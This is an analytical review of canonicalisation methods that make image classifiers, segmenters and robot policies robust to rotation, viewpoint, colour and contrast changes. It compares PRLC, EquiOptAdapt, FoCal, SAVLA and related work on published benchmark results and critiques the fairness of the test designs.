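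The table shows what the prior contributed when a ResNet-50 was fine-tuned. Each rotated score is an average over all eight rotations of every test image.

| Canonicaliser | CIFAR10 upright | CIFAR10 rotated | CIFAR100 upright | CIFAR100 rotated | STL10 upright | STL10 rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 57.8% | 85.8% | 44.9% | 98.3% | 73.9% |
| Trained without the prior | 93.3% | 93.0% | 78.5% | 77.5% | 95.3% | 93.9% |
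| PRLC | 96.2% | 95.3% | 83.4% | 82.1% | 97.0% | 96.4% |

Without the prior, canonicalisation lowered scores on upright CIFAR100 images by more than seven points, and the prior recovered about two-thirds of that. Mondal and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to the small size of the canonicaliser, which cannot map every upright photograph to "no turn". Their experiments with SAM support this. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a segmentation score that rises as more predicted masks closely match the true ones. On upright photographs, SAM scored 62.3 by itself, 59.3 with a canonicaliser of 0.2 million parameters and 62.1 with one of 1.9 million.

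PRLC only works for transformations for which an equivariant network can be built. Even for rotations by arbitrary angles, Mondal and colleagues found this network hard to train on images, so all their image experiments use a fixed set of four or eight rotations.

A year later, two of the same researchers, Panigrahi and Mondal (2024), removed the need for an equivariant network in *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance*. Their method runs an ordinary pretrained network on every rotated copy of the image to get a vector of 128 numbers for each. It scores each copy by the dot product of its vector with a fixed random vector, and selects the copy with the highest score. Training combines the prior with a loss that pushes the vectors for different rotations apart, so that two rotations are less likely to tie.

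EquiOptAdapt has the same structure as FoCal. Each candidate's score depends only on that candidate, so the same proof of invariance applies, but the scorer has to be trained. With quarter-turns on CIFAR10, a ResNet-50 using EquiOptAdapt scored 97.2% on both upright and rotated images. It scored 96.2% with PRLC, and 97.3% on upright images without a canonicaliser. Upright accuracy fell further for a ViT (vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), from 98.1% to 97.0%.

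### FoCal on PRLC's own datasets

Singhal and colleagues compared FoCal with PRLC but not with EquiOptAdapt. They took classifiers from PRLC's joint training and swapped only the canonicaliser, which should favour PRLC. The rotated images were turned by a random multiple of 45 degrees, and the oracle was given the angle.

| Dataset and classifier | Upright: PRLC | Upright: FoCal | Upright: oracle | Rotated: PRLC | Rotated: FoCal | Rotated: oracle |
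|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet-50 | 96.1% | 96.5% | 96.6% | 95.1% | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR10, ViT | 95.8% | 97.4% | 97.6% | 94.8% | 96.0% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR100, ResNet-50 | 83.1% | 83.8% | 84.4% | 81.8% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR100, ViT | 83.9% | 86.3% | 87.1% | 82.2% | 84.4% | 85.5% |
| STL10, ResNet-50 | 95.2% | 96.2% | 97.4% | 94.1% | 95.6% | 96.7% |
| STL10, ViT | 95.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.9% | 95.2% | 96.4% |

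FoCal leads in every row, by 0.4 to 2.2 points on rotated images, and the oracle is only 0.3 to 1.2 points ahead of it. This is a good result for a method that trains no network, especially since it was tested without the diffusion model.

FoCal's lead on STL10 is doubtful, however. Singhal and colleagues ran PRLC's published code with its default settings and got lower scores than Mondal and colleagues had reported. For rotated STL10 images, the original paper reports 96.4% with ResNet-50 and 95.7% with ViT, both higher than FoCal's scores in the table. These figures come from separate training runs, so they don't show that PRLC is better, but FoCal may have been compared with a weak reproduction of it. On CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, FoCal scores higher than both the reproduction and the original figures, though it exceeds the original by only 0.1 points for ResNet-50 on CIFAR100.

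FoCal helped much more when the classifier was an unmodified CLIP, which had no training for this task:

| CLIP on rotated images | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 65.4% | 50.6% | 93.4% |
| FoCal | 93.7% | 76.2% | 97.5% |

Averaging CLIP's predictions over rotated copies also helped, but less on all three datasets. Rotation did little damage on STL10, possibly because its images are 96 pixels wide, while CIFAR images are only 32. Rotating a small image diagonally blurs and crops it, which leaves less detail for CLIP to recognise.

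PRLC's canonicalisers did not transfer well between these datasets. Singhal and colleagues report that using one on a dataset other than its own lowered pose accuracy by 12 to 18%. FoCal applies the same procedure to every dataset, and they report that its pose error varied by less than 3%. The size of FoCal's advantage cannot be calculated from these figures, because one is a drop in accuracy and the other is a variation in error.

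### ImageNet

On ImageNet, all three classifiers were standard versions without any training for canonicalised images.

| Classifier and images | No correction | PRLC | FoCal | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, upright | 73.3% | 63.1% | 64.4% | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50, rotated | 49.0% | 59.2% | 62.4% | 70.8% |
| ViT, upright | 79.4% | 63.7% | 72.7% | 79.4% |
| ViT, rotated | 58.8% | 60.5% | 71.2% | 77.4% |
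| CLIP, upright | 77.1% | 72.1% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| CLIP, rotated | 67.0% | 69.6% | 73.9% | 75.3% |

These numbers come from the results table of Singhal and colleagues and sometimes differ from those in the paper's text. For ViT on rotated images, the table lists 71.2% and the text 71.9%. For ResNet-50, the gain over PRLC is 3.2 points when calculated from the table, but 4.3 in the text. Neither discrepancy changes the order of the methods.

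FoCal raised CLIP's accuracy on rotated images from 67.0% to 73.9%. The oracle reached 75.3%, so FoCal recovered 6.9 of the 8.3 points (83%) that any canonicaliser could have gained. It recovered 67% of the possible gain for ViT and 61% for ResNet-50.

The comparison with PRLC is uneven. PRLC is designed to adapt a model to a known dataset, and its prior has to be trained on photographs like those it will be used on. Instead of training it on ImageNet, Singhal and colleagues reused canonicalisers from the smaller datasets and kept the best one for each classifier. For ResNet-50 and ViT, this was the one trained on STL10, which has ten classes to ImageNet's thousand. That canonicaliser had therefore never learned the usual orientation of most ImageNet objects, whereas CLIP had learned from web photographs of almost everything. The table is a fair guide for someone who has a new dataset and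 doesn't want to train anything, but it doesn't show whether FoCal would beat a PRLC trained on ImageNet.

Canonicalisation worsened performance on upright images, which needed no correction. CLIP lost 1.9 points, ViT lost 6.7 and ResNet-50 lost 8.9. Whether canonicalisation is worthwhile despite these losses depends on how many of a user's images are rotated.

These losses also allow a rough estimate of how often FoCal turned an upright photograph the wrong way. ResNet-50 scored 73.3% on upright images and 49.0% on average over the eight rotations, so it must have averaged about 45.5% over the seven wrong ones. To end up at 64.4%, it would need to receive an upright view about 68% of the time:

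$$0.68 \times 73.3 + 0.32 \times 45.5 \approx 64.4$$

The same calculation gives 72% for ViT. Both figures are close to the 68.9% pose accuracy that CLIP's score achieved without diffusion in the comparison of energies. The ImageNet test also used only CLIP's score, so FoCal probably rotated close to a third of the upright photographs away from upright. If the combined energy's 89.5% pose accuracy carried over to ImageNet, ResNet-50 would lose about 3 points on upright images instead of 8.9, but Stable Diffusion would have to run on every candidate.

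For CLIP, the calculation gives 84%, although FoCal should have chosen the same views for all three classifiers. The estimate assumes that wrongly turned images are as hard to classify as the average image at a wrong angle. That assumption fails when one CLIP model chooses the view and another classifies it. FoCal selects a sideways picture when it matches some class name unusually well, and that name is probably often the correct one. CLIP can still classify such a picture, while a ResNet-50 with different weaknesses may not. FoCal's mistakes therefore affect CLIP less than the other downstream models, and CLIP's small loss of accuracy on upright images is a poor guide to how much other classifiers would lose.

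### Segmentation with SAM

For segmentation, Singhal and colleagues repeated PRLC's test with SAM on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. They used only quarter-turns and included the diffusion energy. Without correction, SAM had an mAP of 62.1 on rotated photographs. PRLC and FoCal both raised it to 65.9, and the oracle reached 66.3 (the figure in the paper's table; its text has 66.9). FoCal picked the correct rotation for 88.9% of the photographs and PRLC for 86.8%.

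Rotation lowered SAM's mAP by 4.2 points in total. Both methods recovered 3.8 of them, and a perfect canonicaliser would have added another 0.4, so FoCal's better pose accuracy could barely raise the score. By the same kind of estimate as for ImageNet, a wrong quarter-turn lowers SAM's mAP by about 5.6 points, so orienting 2.1% more of the photographs correctly would add roughly 0.1 points.

Rotation does SAM so little harm partly because of its prompts. In Mondal and colleagues' set-up, SAM receives the true box around each object and only has to trace the outline inside it. Mask R-CNN is an older segmenter that has to find and name the objects itself. Its mAP fell from 45.6 on upright photographs to an average of 27.7 over the four rotations, and PRLC brought it back to 44.5. Testing FoCal on such a model would measure its value for segmentation better than testing it on SAM with perfect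 boxes.

The absolute scores are not comparable between the papers. Mondal and colleagues report that SAM scores 58.8 on rotated COCO photographs without correction and 62.1 with PRLC. Both scores are several points below those of Singhal and colleagues, who used the same pretrained canonicaliser and do not explain the difference. PRLC improves the score by a similar amount in both papers, 3.4 and 3.8 points.

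On COCO, the trained methods need much less computation than FoCal. Panigrahi and Mondal processed the validation set with SAM in 2 hours 29 minutes. Adding PRLC took 4.0% longer, and adding EquiOptAdapt took 1.3% longer. With EquiOptAdapt, mAP on rotated photographs was 62.30, almost the same as the 62.32 of plain SAM on upright ones. FoCal runs CLIP once and Stable Diffusion ten times for each of its four candidates. When the images are known to resemble COCO and quarter-turns are the only problem, a trained canonicaliser gives the same masks with much less computation. FoCal is more attractive when there is no suitable training set, or when the next job will involve a different transformation.

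### Rotated objects on upright backgrounds

Independent evidence on large photographs comes from SI-Score, a test set of ImageNet objects cut out, transformed and pasted onto other backgrounds. In the rotation part, only the object is turned. This differs from a tilted camera, because turning the whole picture until the object is upright leaves the background tilted. A method that chooses a rotation by scoring the whole picture may therefore leave it unchanged.

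Schmidt and Stober tested ITS, their tree search, on SI-Score with a ViT trained on ImageNet. According to *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, ITS raised the ViT's score from 38.8% to 49.0%. Training the ViT to concentrate on foreground objects gave at most 46.2%, while averaging over rotated copies did about as well as ITS. Schmidt and Stober also show that the ViT's predicted label for a taxi in front of a mountain view changed frequently as the picture turned.

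ITS was less useful for the other transformations in SI-Score. It barely changed accuracy when objects varied in size, and slightly reduced it when they varied in position. Schmidt and Stober suspect that the classifier already handles these variations because ImageNet photographs contain objects of many sizes and in many places. A search that can shift the image may also centre the wrong object, and nothing in the score corrects this mistake.

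Lindner and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and tried 17 evenly spaced rotations of each image. They compared two scores:

| Score for choosing the rotation | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 48.0% |
| Logit energy | 48.3% |
| Distance to the nearest training images of the predicted class | 60.7% |

Both searches used the same classifier and chose from the same 17 rotations, so the 12.4-point gap between them comes from the score alone. For the nearest-neighbour score, Lindner and colleagues stored features from up to 100 training images per class, using only images that the ResNet-50 classified correctly. Despite the size of this collection, the search took less than 5% longer than with logit energy. They did not report an oracle, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from wrong rotations and how much from strange backgrounds.

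### What this means for energies built on logits

The ResNet-50 result is a reason not to choose a view by a classifier's raw logit energy. ITS also starts from the logit energy but looks for sharp peaks in it. Besides gaining ten points on SI-Score, it raised accuracy on rotated, scaled and sheared German traffic signs from 32.0% to 66.4% in Schmidt and Stober's tests. The change in energy from one angle to the next may therefore be more informative than its value at any single angle. The SI-Score results can't confirm this, because ITS was run on a ViT and the raw energy method on a ResNet-50.

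FoCal's CLIP energy is also built on logits, yet it raised ResNet-50's accuracy on rotated ImageNet photographs from 49.0% to 62.4%. One reason may be that CLIP's training makes its similarities easier to compare between images, which a search over rotations requires. Training does not penalise an ordinary classifier if all its logits are higher for a sideways dog than for an upright one. CLIP's training also compares different images with the same caption. If one image's similarity to every caption went up, it would become a better false match for all the other captions in the batch, and the loss would rise.

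FoCal also uses a separate, large CLIP model to evaluate images, so it does not depend on a ResNet-50 to detect when its own predictions are unreliable. FoCal's formula, which favours a single strong match, may also help.

The difference may also come from the photographs. When a whole photograph is turned on its side, the ground, sky and walls turn with it, and all of them can help CLIP find the right way up. On SI-Score, the background would suggest the wrong orientation. Singhal and colleagues did not test FoCal on SI-Score, and Lindner and colleagues did not test CLIP's energy, so nobody yet knows how much of FoCal's success is due to CLIP and how much to easier pictures.

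CLIP's energy is still far from ideal, since it makes mistakes on upright ImageNet photographs. Nearest neighbours worked well, which suggests using CLIP's internal features instead of its final similarities. Mason and colleagues found that CLIP's middle layers often contained information about pose that was largely gone by the last layer, but FoCal's CLIP energy uses only the final output. A distance score on those middle layers would need stored reference photographs, but still no network training.

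## Three-dimensional viewpoint

Walking round a chair reveals parts of it that a single photograph doesn't show, whereas rotating the photograph only moves its pixels. To generate candidate images from other viewpoints, FoCal therefore has to reconstruct the object in three dimensions from a single picture, and errors in the reconstruction affect every later step.

### From one photograph to sixty views

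For each photograph, the program works as follows:

1. It cuts the object out of its background, using a mask of the object's outline.
2. A generator called TRELLIS builds a 3D object from the cut-out.
3. The program renders this object from 60 directions: 12 positions around it, 30 degrees apart, at each of five heights from 60 degrees below to 60 degrees above.
4. It computes FoCal's combined energy for each picture and selects the lowest.
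5. OV-Seg, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on pictures without backgrounds, names the object.

*Structured 3D Latents for Scalable and Versatile 3D Generation* (2024) introduces TRELLIS, which builds an object in two stages. It divides space into a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 cells, and a first network predicts which cells the object's surface passes through, usually about 20,000. A second network gives each of these cells a list of numbers that describes the local shape and colour. A decoder then turns the numbers into something a computer can render, such as a cloud of small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs.

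Both networks start from random noise and take the photograph into account through its DINOv2 features. In training, each network sees mixtures of a real example $x_0$ and noise $\epsilon$,

$$x(t) = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

and learns to predict the direction from one to the other, $\epsilon - x_0$. To generate an object, the program follows the predicted direction backwards from pure noise. The training set held about 500,000 digital objects, so TRELLIS has seen the backs of a great many chairs and can supply a plausible one for a chair photographed from the front.

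### What the generator has to invent

A photograph of the front of a chair does not show the back, so TRELLIS has to fill it in, as with the car photographed from behind. A photograph of the real back would lead to a different 3D object, so the proof of invariance does not cover searches that start from the two photographs. Even two runs on the same photograph can produce different chairs, because each starts from different noise. The object's position varies less, at least for photographs close to TRELLIS's training data, because TRELLIS tends to place the objects in them upright.

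A classifier can tolerate some of this. If both invented chairs look like chairs, they get the same label even though the pictures differ, which is the approximate invariance that Singhal and colleagues claim. However, the photographs that most need correction give the generator the least information. If the input already shows a typical view, the canonical view is mostly a copy of it, but if the input shows the underside of a truck, the generator has to invent most of the surfaces in the typical view.

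The generator also limits FoCal's viewpoint correction to one cut-out object at a time. *Building Rome from a Single Image* (2026) explains that the generator's successor, TRELLIS 2, is still trained on single objects that are centred and scaled to a standard size. It does not recover where objects stand in a scene or how large they are, and fitting a whole scene into its fixed grid would lose detail.

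### Objaverse-LVIS

The larger of FoCal's two viewpoint tests uses Objaverse-LVIS, a collection of 46,207 3D objects in 1,156 categories. Singhal and colleagues rendered 36 input pictures of each object from above the horizon. Many labels overlap, such as "orange" and "mandarin orange", so they kept an object only if OV-Seg classified at least 10% of its pictures correctly and the object's most frequent label was at least 33% more common than the runner-up. This left 14,789 objects, about a third.

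The filter removes confusing labels, but it also removes every object that OV-Seg cannot recognise from any angle, for which a better view would not help. The accuracy figures therefore apply only to objects that the classifier recognises in at least four of the 36 pictures.

Singhal and colleagues then ranked each object's pictures by the probability that OV-Seg gave to the correct label, and tested FoCal on the first, 13th, 25th and last. On the last, the worst view of each object, accuracy rose from 12.0% to 62.0% (61.6% in the paper's table). This is the most striking result in the paper, but a comparison with test-time augmentation shows that most of it does not come from FoCal's choice of view. The augmentation took random pictures from the same 60 renders and averaged OV-Seg's predictions over them:

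| Pictures given to OV-Seg | Average accuracy | Best input views | Worst input views |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random render | 67.8% | 75.3% | 56.2% |
| Five random renders | 75.2% | 83.9% | 62.6% |
| Ten random renders | 76.4% | 85.1% | 63.7% |
| FoCal's first choice | 79.5% | 93.3% | 61.6% |
| FoCal's top five | 84.1% | 93.9% | 70.4% |
| FoCal's top ten | 84.5% | 93.4% | 71.3% |

For the worst views, replacing the input with a single random render raises accuracy from 12.0% to 56.2%, even though two-fifths of the 60 renders show the object from below. Picking the lowest-energy render instead adds 5.4 points. Re-rendering therefore accounts for 44.2 of the 49.6 points gained, or 89%, and ranking accounts for the rest.

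Ranking matters much more for the best input views, where it adds 18 points. This is probably because a good photograph leads to a good 3D object, but some of its renders are easier to recognise than others, so choosing among them helps. If TRELLIS builds the wrong object from a bad photograph, no view of it will help. Picking the best of the 60 renders using the true label would show how often this happens, but Singhal and colleagues do not report such a test.

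Averaging the predictions over FoCal's five best views raises its average accuracy by 4.6 points and its accuracy on the worst views by 8.8, and going from five to ten adds very little. Averaging probably helps because the invented surfaces look more convincing from some directions than others. Five random renders score 62.6% on the worst views, slightly more than FoCal's first choice, and they require neither CLIP's ranking nor Stable Diffusion, which suggests a method for bad views that needs less computation. Singhal and colleagues blur the logits for both methods, presumably across neighbouring views, so even the result for a "single" render may depend slightly on the views around it.

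Testing on Objaverse may also make the generator look better than it is. According to *Text-Image Conditioned 3D Generation* (2026), a substantial part of TRELLIS's training set comes from Objaverse, including the original collection. TRELLIS may therefore have trained on some of FoCal's test objects, in which case it could have partly memorised their hidden sides. Neither paper measures the overlap.

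### Frames on which the classifier had already failed

The second test avoids this problem by using real objects. CO3D contains 18,619 videos in which a camera circles an object from one of 51 everyday categories. Singhal and colleagues selected videos in which OV-Seg gave the correct label a probability above 80% in at least one frame and below a threshold, either 30% or 50%, in at least one other. From each selected video, they took a random frame below the threshold.

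This gave 11,157 frames for the lower threshold and 12,186 for the higher one. GPT-4o mini, a small vision-language model, then checked every frame and kept only those with an accurate mask and a single sharp object entirely inside the picture. This left 1,504 and 1,865 frames, or about one in seven. The program rendered only 12 views for each, all from 30 degrees above.

| Picture given to OV-Seg | Frames below 30% | Frames below 50% |
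|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 5.7% | 28.5% |
| Original frame, rotated at random in its own plane | 38.8% | 46.6% |
| TRELLIS render from one fixed direction | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| FoCal's choice among 12 renders | 49.5% | 55.3% |

Turning the picture by a random angle (second row) raises accuracy from 5.7% to 38.8%, three-quarters of FoCal's total gain. This is surprising because the method uses no 3D model and doesn't try to find a typical view. It also does harm on ordinary photographs, and in FoCal's own ImageNet test it lowered CLIP's accuracy by ten points.

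The way Singhal and colleagues chose the frames explains this. A classifier might recognise a chair in 24 of 36 views, with the 12 failures scattered at random. If a test starts from one of the failures, accuracy is 0%. Replacing that view with one of the other 35 at random raises expected accuracy to 24 in 35, or 69%, although the new view is no more typical than the average one. If the test starts from a success, the same swap lowers expected accuracy from 100% to 23 in 35, or 66%. Almost any change therefore looks like an improvement when frames are selected because the classifier failed on them, and looks harmful when the best views are selected.

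Failures depend partly on the starting view. On Objaverse, a random render made from the best view scores 19 points higher than one made from the worst. But the size of the gain from random rotation shows that a small disturbance was enough to remove many of the CO3D failures. Singhal and colleagues suggest that selecting for difficulty may pick out frames that behave like adversarial examples, pictures that sit at an extreme point of the classifier's output. They also suggest that an in-plane rotation may partly mimic moving around the object.

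Comparing the last two rows is the fairest way to measure the energy's effect on CO3D, since both use the same generator. Ranking adds 3.6 points at the lower threshold and 1.9 at the higher one. The second gain is about 35 of 1,865 frames, and the results have no error bars. However, CO3D is not an ideal test of ranking. Its cameras circle at a fairly constant height and rarely tilt, so TRELLIS receives views close to its training data and a fixed direction works well.

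A further test on Objaverse started from randomly chosen views, which makes it a better guide to ordinary use. Singhal and colleagues tilted each view by a random multiple of 45 degrees, because TRELLIS's training pictures had no tilt. FoCal first picked an in-plane rotation, then tried 12 views at each of five tilts around it. FoCal beat the fixed TRELLIS view at every level of difficulty. It also beat the uncorrected classifier on bad views, but did somewhat worse on good ones.

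FoCal shows the same loss on the untilted objects. Every object that passed the filter has some views that OV-Seg names correctly, so uncorrected accuracy on the best views should be close to 100%, compared with 93.3% for FoCal. As with in-plane rotation, the overall benefit depends on how common bad views are.

### Moving the camera instead of the object

In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues let the search move a camera through a virtual scene, as a robot might move to find a better position. The camera has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for direction and tilt. They used eight scenes, listed in their slides as bicycle, flowers, garden, treehill, bonsai, room, stump and kitchen. Each scene is a Gaussian splat, which represents a place with a large number of coloured blobs fitted to many photographs of it.

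The results are pictures showing, for each scene, the starting view, a random view and the lowest-energy view the search found. The camera usually ends up roughly upright and facing a prominent object, though some searches fail. Singhal and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and give no measure of accuracy, such as how often a classifier labels the object correctly before and after the camera moves. The random view is also a weak comparison, because the search picks the best of at least 150 views.

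This search has to invent less than one that starts from a single photograph, because a splat records real surfaces from many sides. However, a robot without a splat would have to travel to each position to see the view from there. The search can also move to a different object. All 60 renders of a chair show the same chair, but a camera that starts in front of a bicycle can lower its energy by turning to a bench. That may suit exploration, but it would not help a robot that has to identify the object in front of it.

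### Robots with a known training view

Recent robotics research has found a narrower use for viewpoint canonicalisation. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. It often learns from demonstrations filmed by a fixed camera. *GS-VLA* (2026) reports that when the camera moves, one such model's success rate falls from 92.4% to 9.3% in the worst group of test tasks.

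Here the position of the training camera defines the canonical view, so the program doesn't need an energy to find it. Much less of the picture is missing, too. *GS-VLA* points out that mounted cameras usually drift by only a few centimetres, which exposes a thin band along the edges of objects. The area of this band grows in proportion to the movement, so a small network can fill it in.

These methods have an easier task but bring other requirements. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) leaves the robot's model unchanged and synthesises the picture that the training camera would have taken, but it needs the parameters of both cameras. *VistaBot* (2026) avoids calibration at test time by estimating the geometry itself, moving the visible points into the training camera's frame and rendering them there. *Homeward* (2026) notes that *AnyCamVLA* fine-tunes its view-synthesis model, while *GS-VLA* trains its own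 module and needs camera positions and depth.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SAVLA*, combine canonicalisation with an equivariant network. Their system corrects rotations of a table-top scene about the vertical axis, which is equivalent to a camera that circles the table. A small network with 90,000 parameters scores eight candidate rotations, 45 degrees apart, and the program combines their probabilities $p_k$ into a single angle:

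$$\hat\theta = \operatorname{atan2}\Big(\sum_k p_k \sin\theta_k,\ \sum_k p_k \cos\theta_k\Big)$$

If the network gives 60% to no rotation and 40% to 45 degrees, the estimate is about 18 degrees. The estimate can therefore be any angle even with only eight candidates, whereas FoCal is limited to its grid points.

The program then warps the picture as if the whole scene were painted on the table:

$$H(\theta) = K\left(R_\theta + \tfrac{1}{d}\,t_\theta\, n^\top\right)K^{-1}$$

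Here $R_\theta$ and $t_\theta$ are the camera rotation and shift equivalent to rotating the scene, $n$ and $d$ are the direction and distance of the table's surface, and $K$ describes the camera's lens. The warp is exact for points on the table but distorts anything that rises above the surface, because tall objects shift against the background when the camera moves.

Training follows the same idea as PRLC's prior. Li and colleagues treat every demonstration frame as already canonical, warp copies of it by random angles and train the small network to recover the differences. They then rescale its estimates using 12 simulated frames with known angles. An unchanged vision-language model takes the corrected picture as input. A new network, equivariant by design, receives the estimated angle separately and produces the movements.

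The baseline was GR00T N1.5, a robot model from NVIDIA, with a movement network of similar size and the same training demonstrations. Both systems attempted LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks in four groups. The scores under rotation are averages over 13 angles from −30 to 30 degrees.

| LIBERO tasks | Original view: GR00T | Original view: SAVLA | Rotated: GR00T | Rotated: SAVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
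| Spatial | 95.3% | 96.7% | 40.5% | 81.8% |
| Object | 92.4% | 92.9% | 26.0% | 53.9% |
| Goal | 91.6% | 97.5% | 41.5% | 90.4% |
| Long | 66.7% | 79.3% | 22.7% | 25.4% |

On the Goal tasks, Li and colleagues also tested the two components separately. Canonicalisation alone raised the baseline from 41.5% to 63.5%, and the equivariant network without canonicalisation reached 46.0%, both far below the full system's 90.4%. In the canonicalisation test, the program also rotated the arm's recorded state into the canonical frame and turned the predicted movements back, so the baseline's remaining shortfall does not come from movements that fail to turn with the scene.

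In two oracle tests, giving the system the true angle raised its score only from 90.4% to 90.9%, but replacing the warped picture with a real one from the training position raised it to 97.3%. The small network therefore estimates the rotation well enough, and most of the remaining errors come from the warp. This fits FoCal's results on the worst Objaverse views, where the quality of the new picture also seems to matter more than the choice among pictures.

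SAVLA's results were less convincing on a real robot arm. In a pick-and-place task with 20 attempts at each of seven camera angles, it succeeded 57.1% of the time and the baseline 47.9%. That is a difference of 13 successes in 140 attempts, which could be due to chance. SAVLA's success rate still fell from 75% at the original angle to 45% at 30 degrees in either direction.

### Training on many views

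The alternative is to show the model more viewpoints in training. On the Goal tasks, Li and colleagues retrained their baseline with pictures rendered from the 13 test angles, which raised its score from 41.5% to 74.5%, still 16 points below SAVLA. *InfiNoVA* (2026) used synthesised views to train a policy (the part of a robot system that chooses actions) for four tasks. With random camera positions, a policy trained on a single view succeeded in 7.5% of attempts, while one trained on the extra views succeeded in 40.5%. This recovers about 57% of the drop caused by the change of viewpoint.

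For CLIP, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Omniview-Tuning*, assembled 4.6 million captioned pictures of about 95,000 objects from many angles. A vision-language model wrote the captions. Because it too misnamed objects from strange angles, Ruan and colleagues included the correct category in its instructions. They then added a second term to CLIP's usual training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in O_i} \max\big(d(z_{ij}, \bar z_i) + m,\ 0\big)$$

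Here $z_{ij}$ is the embedding of object $i$ from view $j$, $\bar z_i$ is a weighted average of that object's embeddings, $d$ is the cosine distance and $m$ is a margin. The set $O_i$ contains only the five views farthest from the average. Training moves these outliers toward the average and leaves the other views alone, to disturb CLIP's existing knowledge as little as possible. For the same reason, it updates only 6.6 million added parameters in a model of 151 million.

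The table shows the accuracy of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, before and after this training:

| Test | Small model: before | Small model: after | Large model: before | Large model: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual viewpoints (average of four tests) | 42.8% | 52.4% | 53.4% | 62.3% |
| ImageNet | 66.5% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR100 | 75.8% | 65.0% | 83.7% | 79.2% |
| Sketches | 53.6% | 45.8% | 63.2% | 61.9% |
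| Art and other renditions | 61.0% | 50.3% | 74.5% | 71.3% |

A medium-sized model gained 10.2 points on unusual viewpoints. Ruan and colleagues describe the loss on other kinds of unusual images as minimal. It averaged 2.6 points for the small model, but that average includes losses of 8 to 11 points on sketches and renditions, offset by a gain of 8 points on another test. ImageNet accuracy rose, but the training data included ImageNet's training pictures.

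The gains behind the viewpoint average are also uneven. For the small model, 59% of the gain comes from one test, ImageNet-V+, whose creators also made one of the collections in the training set. On MIRO, another of the four tests, accuracy rose by only 2.4 points.

*Probing CLIP's Comprehension of 360-Degree Textual and Visual Semantics* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder for 360-degree panoramas, using a similarly small set of added parameters. It reports that the fine-tuned models have a stable understanding of these images that the original models lack.

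Better general training may reduce the need for these methods. Among large models of the same design, OpenAI's original CLIP averages 48.0% on the four viewpoint tests, OpenCLIP 53.4%, and MetaCLIP, a later version trained on 2.5 billion web images, 62.7%. MetaCLIP slightly exceeds OpenCLIP with Omniview-Tuning, even without viewpoint-specific training, and applying the tuning to MetaCLIP adds only 1.8 points.

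## Colour, contrast and day–night changes

A change of lighting usually hides less than a change of viewpoint. If a lamp turns a kitchen orange, a chair in it keeps its outline and stays fully visible, so a program can correct the colour with simple arithmetic. FoCal corrects colour and contrast in this way. Night photographs are harder to correct because the camera records little light and a lot of noise, so a program that turns night into day has to guess what the camera missed.

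### Formulas for colour and contrast

To distort colours, Singhal and colleagues multiply the three channels by constants, just as FoCal's corrections do, following the von Kries model of 1905. They draw two numbers, $u$ and $v$, at random between −1 and 1 and compute the constants from them:

$$L_R = \frac{e^{-u}}{z}, \qquad L_G = \frac{1}{z}, \qquad L_B = \frac{e^{-v}}{z}, \qquad z = \sqrt{e^{-2u} + e^{-2v} + 1}$$

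These two numbers are log-chrominances. The logarithm of the ratio of green to red is $u$, and the logarithm of the ratio of green to blue is $v$. Dividing by $z$ makes the squares of the three constants add up to 1. (In the published formula for $z$ one exponent is in the wrong place, almost certainly a misprint.)

The most extreme blue cast has $u = 1$ and $v = -1$. Then $z$ is 2.92, and the constants are 0.126 for red, 0.342 for green and 0.931 for blue, so blue gets 7.4 times the weight of red. A mid-grey wall with a value of 0.5 in every channel becomes deep blue, with values of 0.063, 0.171 and 0.466.

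The correction with $u = -1$ and $v = 1$ has the same three constants in reverse order. Multiplying each constant by its counterpart gives 0.117 in all three channels, so the wall is grey again but at only 12% of its original value. Unless the code rescales the result, CLIP scores and classifies a much darker picture than the original.

For contrast, Singhal and colleagues use gamma correction and draw the logarithm of the exponent between −2 and 2, which gives exponents from 0.135 to 7.39. The lowest exponent raises a pixel value of 0.5 to 0.91, making the picture look washed out, while the highest lowers it to 0.006, which is almost black. Half of the exponents lie between 0.37 and 2.72, which map the same pixel to values between 0.78 and 0.15, and most of the picture should still be legible.

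### What the corrections gained

On CIFAR100 and ImageNet, FoCal raised CLIP's accuracy on colour-shifted images by 9.9 points on average, and by nearly 15 points for large shifts. On contrast-shifted images, it raised accuracy by 4.1 points on average and by nearly 12 for large shifts. The average gain was lower for contrast probably because many of the exponents were mild and left little to correct.

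These tests left out the diffusion model, so CLIP models both chose and classified the pictures. The chosen pictures might therefore have suited only CLIP. To check this, Singhal and colleagues repeated the contrast test with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, and found the same trend, with large gains for the strongest changes. CLIP's choice of contrast evidently helps other models too. They did not report the same check for colour.

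The main weakness of these results is that the distortions are synthetic and belong to the same family as the corrections. FoCal undoes von Kries scalings and contrast exponents by searching over transformations of the same kind. A contrast exponent of 7.39, for example, has an exact inverse, 0.135, at the other end of the same range. Real lighting seldom fits one formula. In a room with a window and a lamp, one side of a face may look blue and the other orange, and no single set of three channel scalings can correct both.

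Cameras also lose information that a formula cannot restore. Most image files store 256 levels per channel. If a picture darkened with an exponent of 7.39 were saved in such a file, every pixel that started below 0.43 would round to zero, and brightening the file would leave them all black. A test that distorts and corrects an image without saving it in between avoids this loss.

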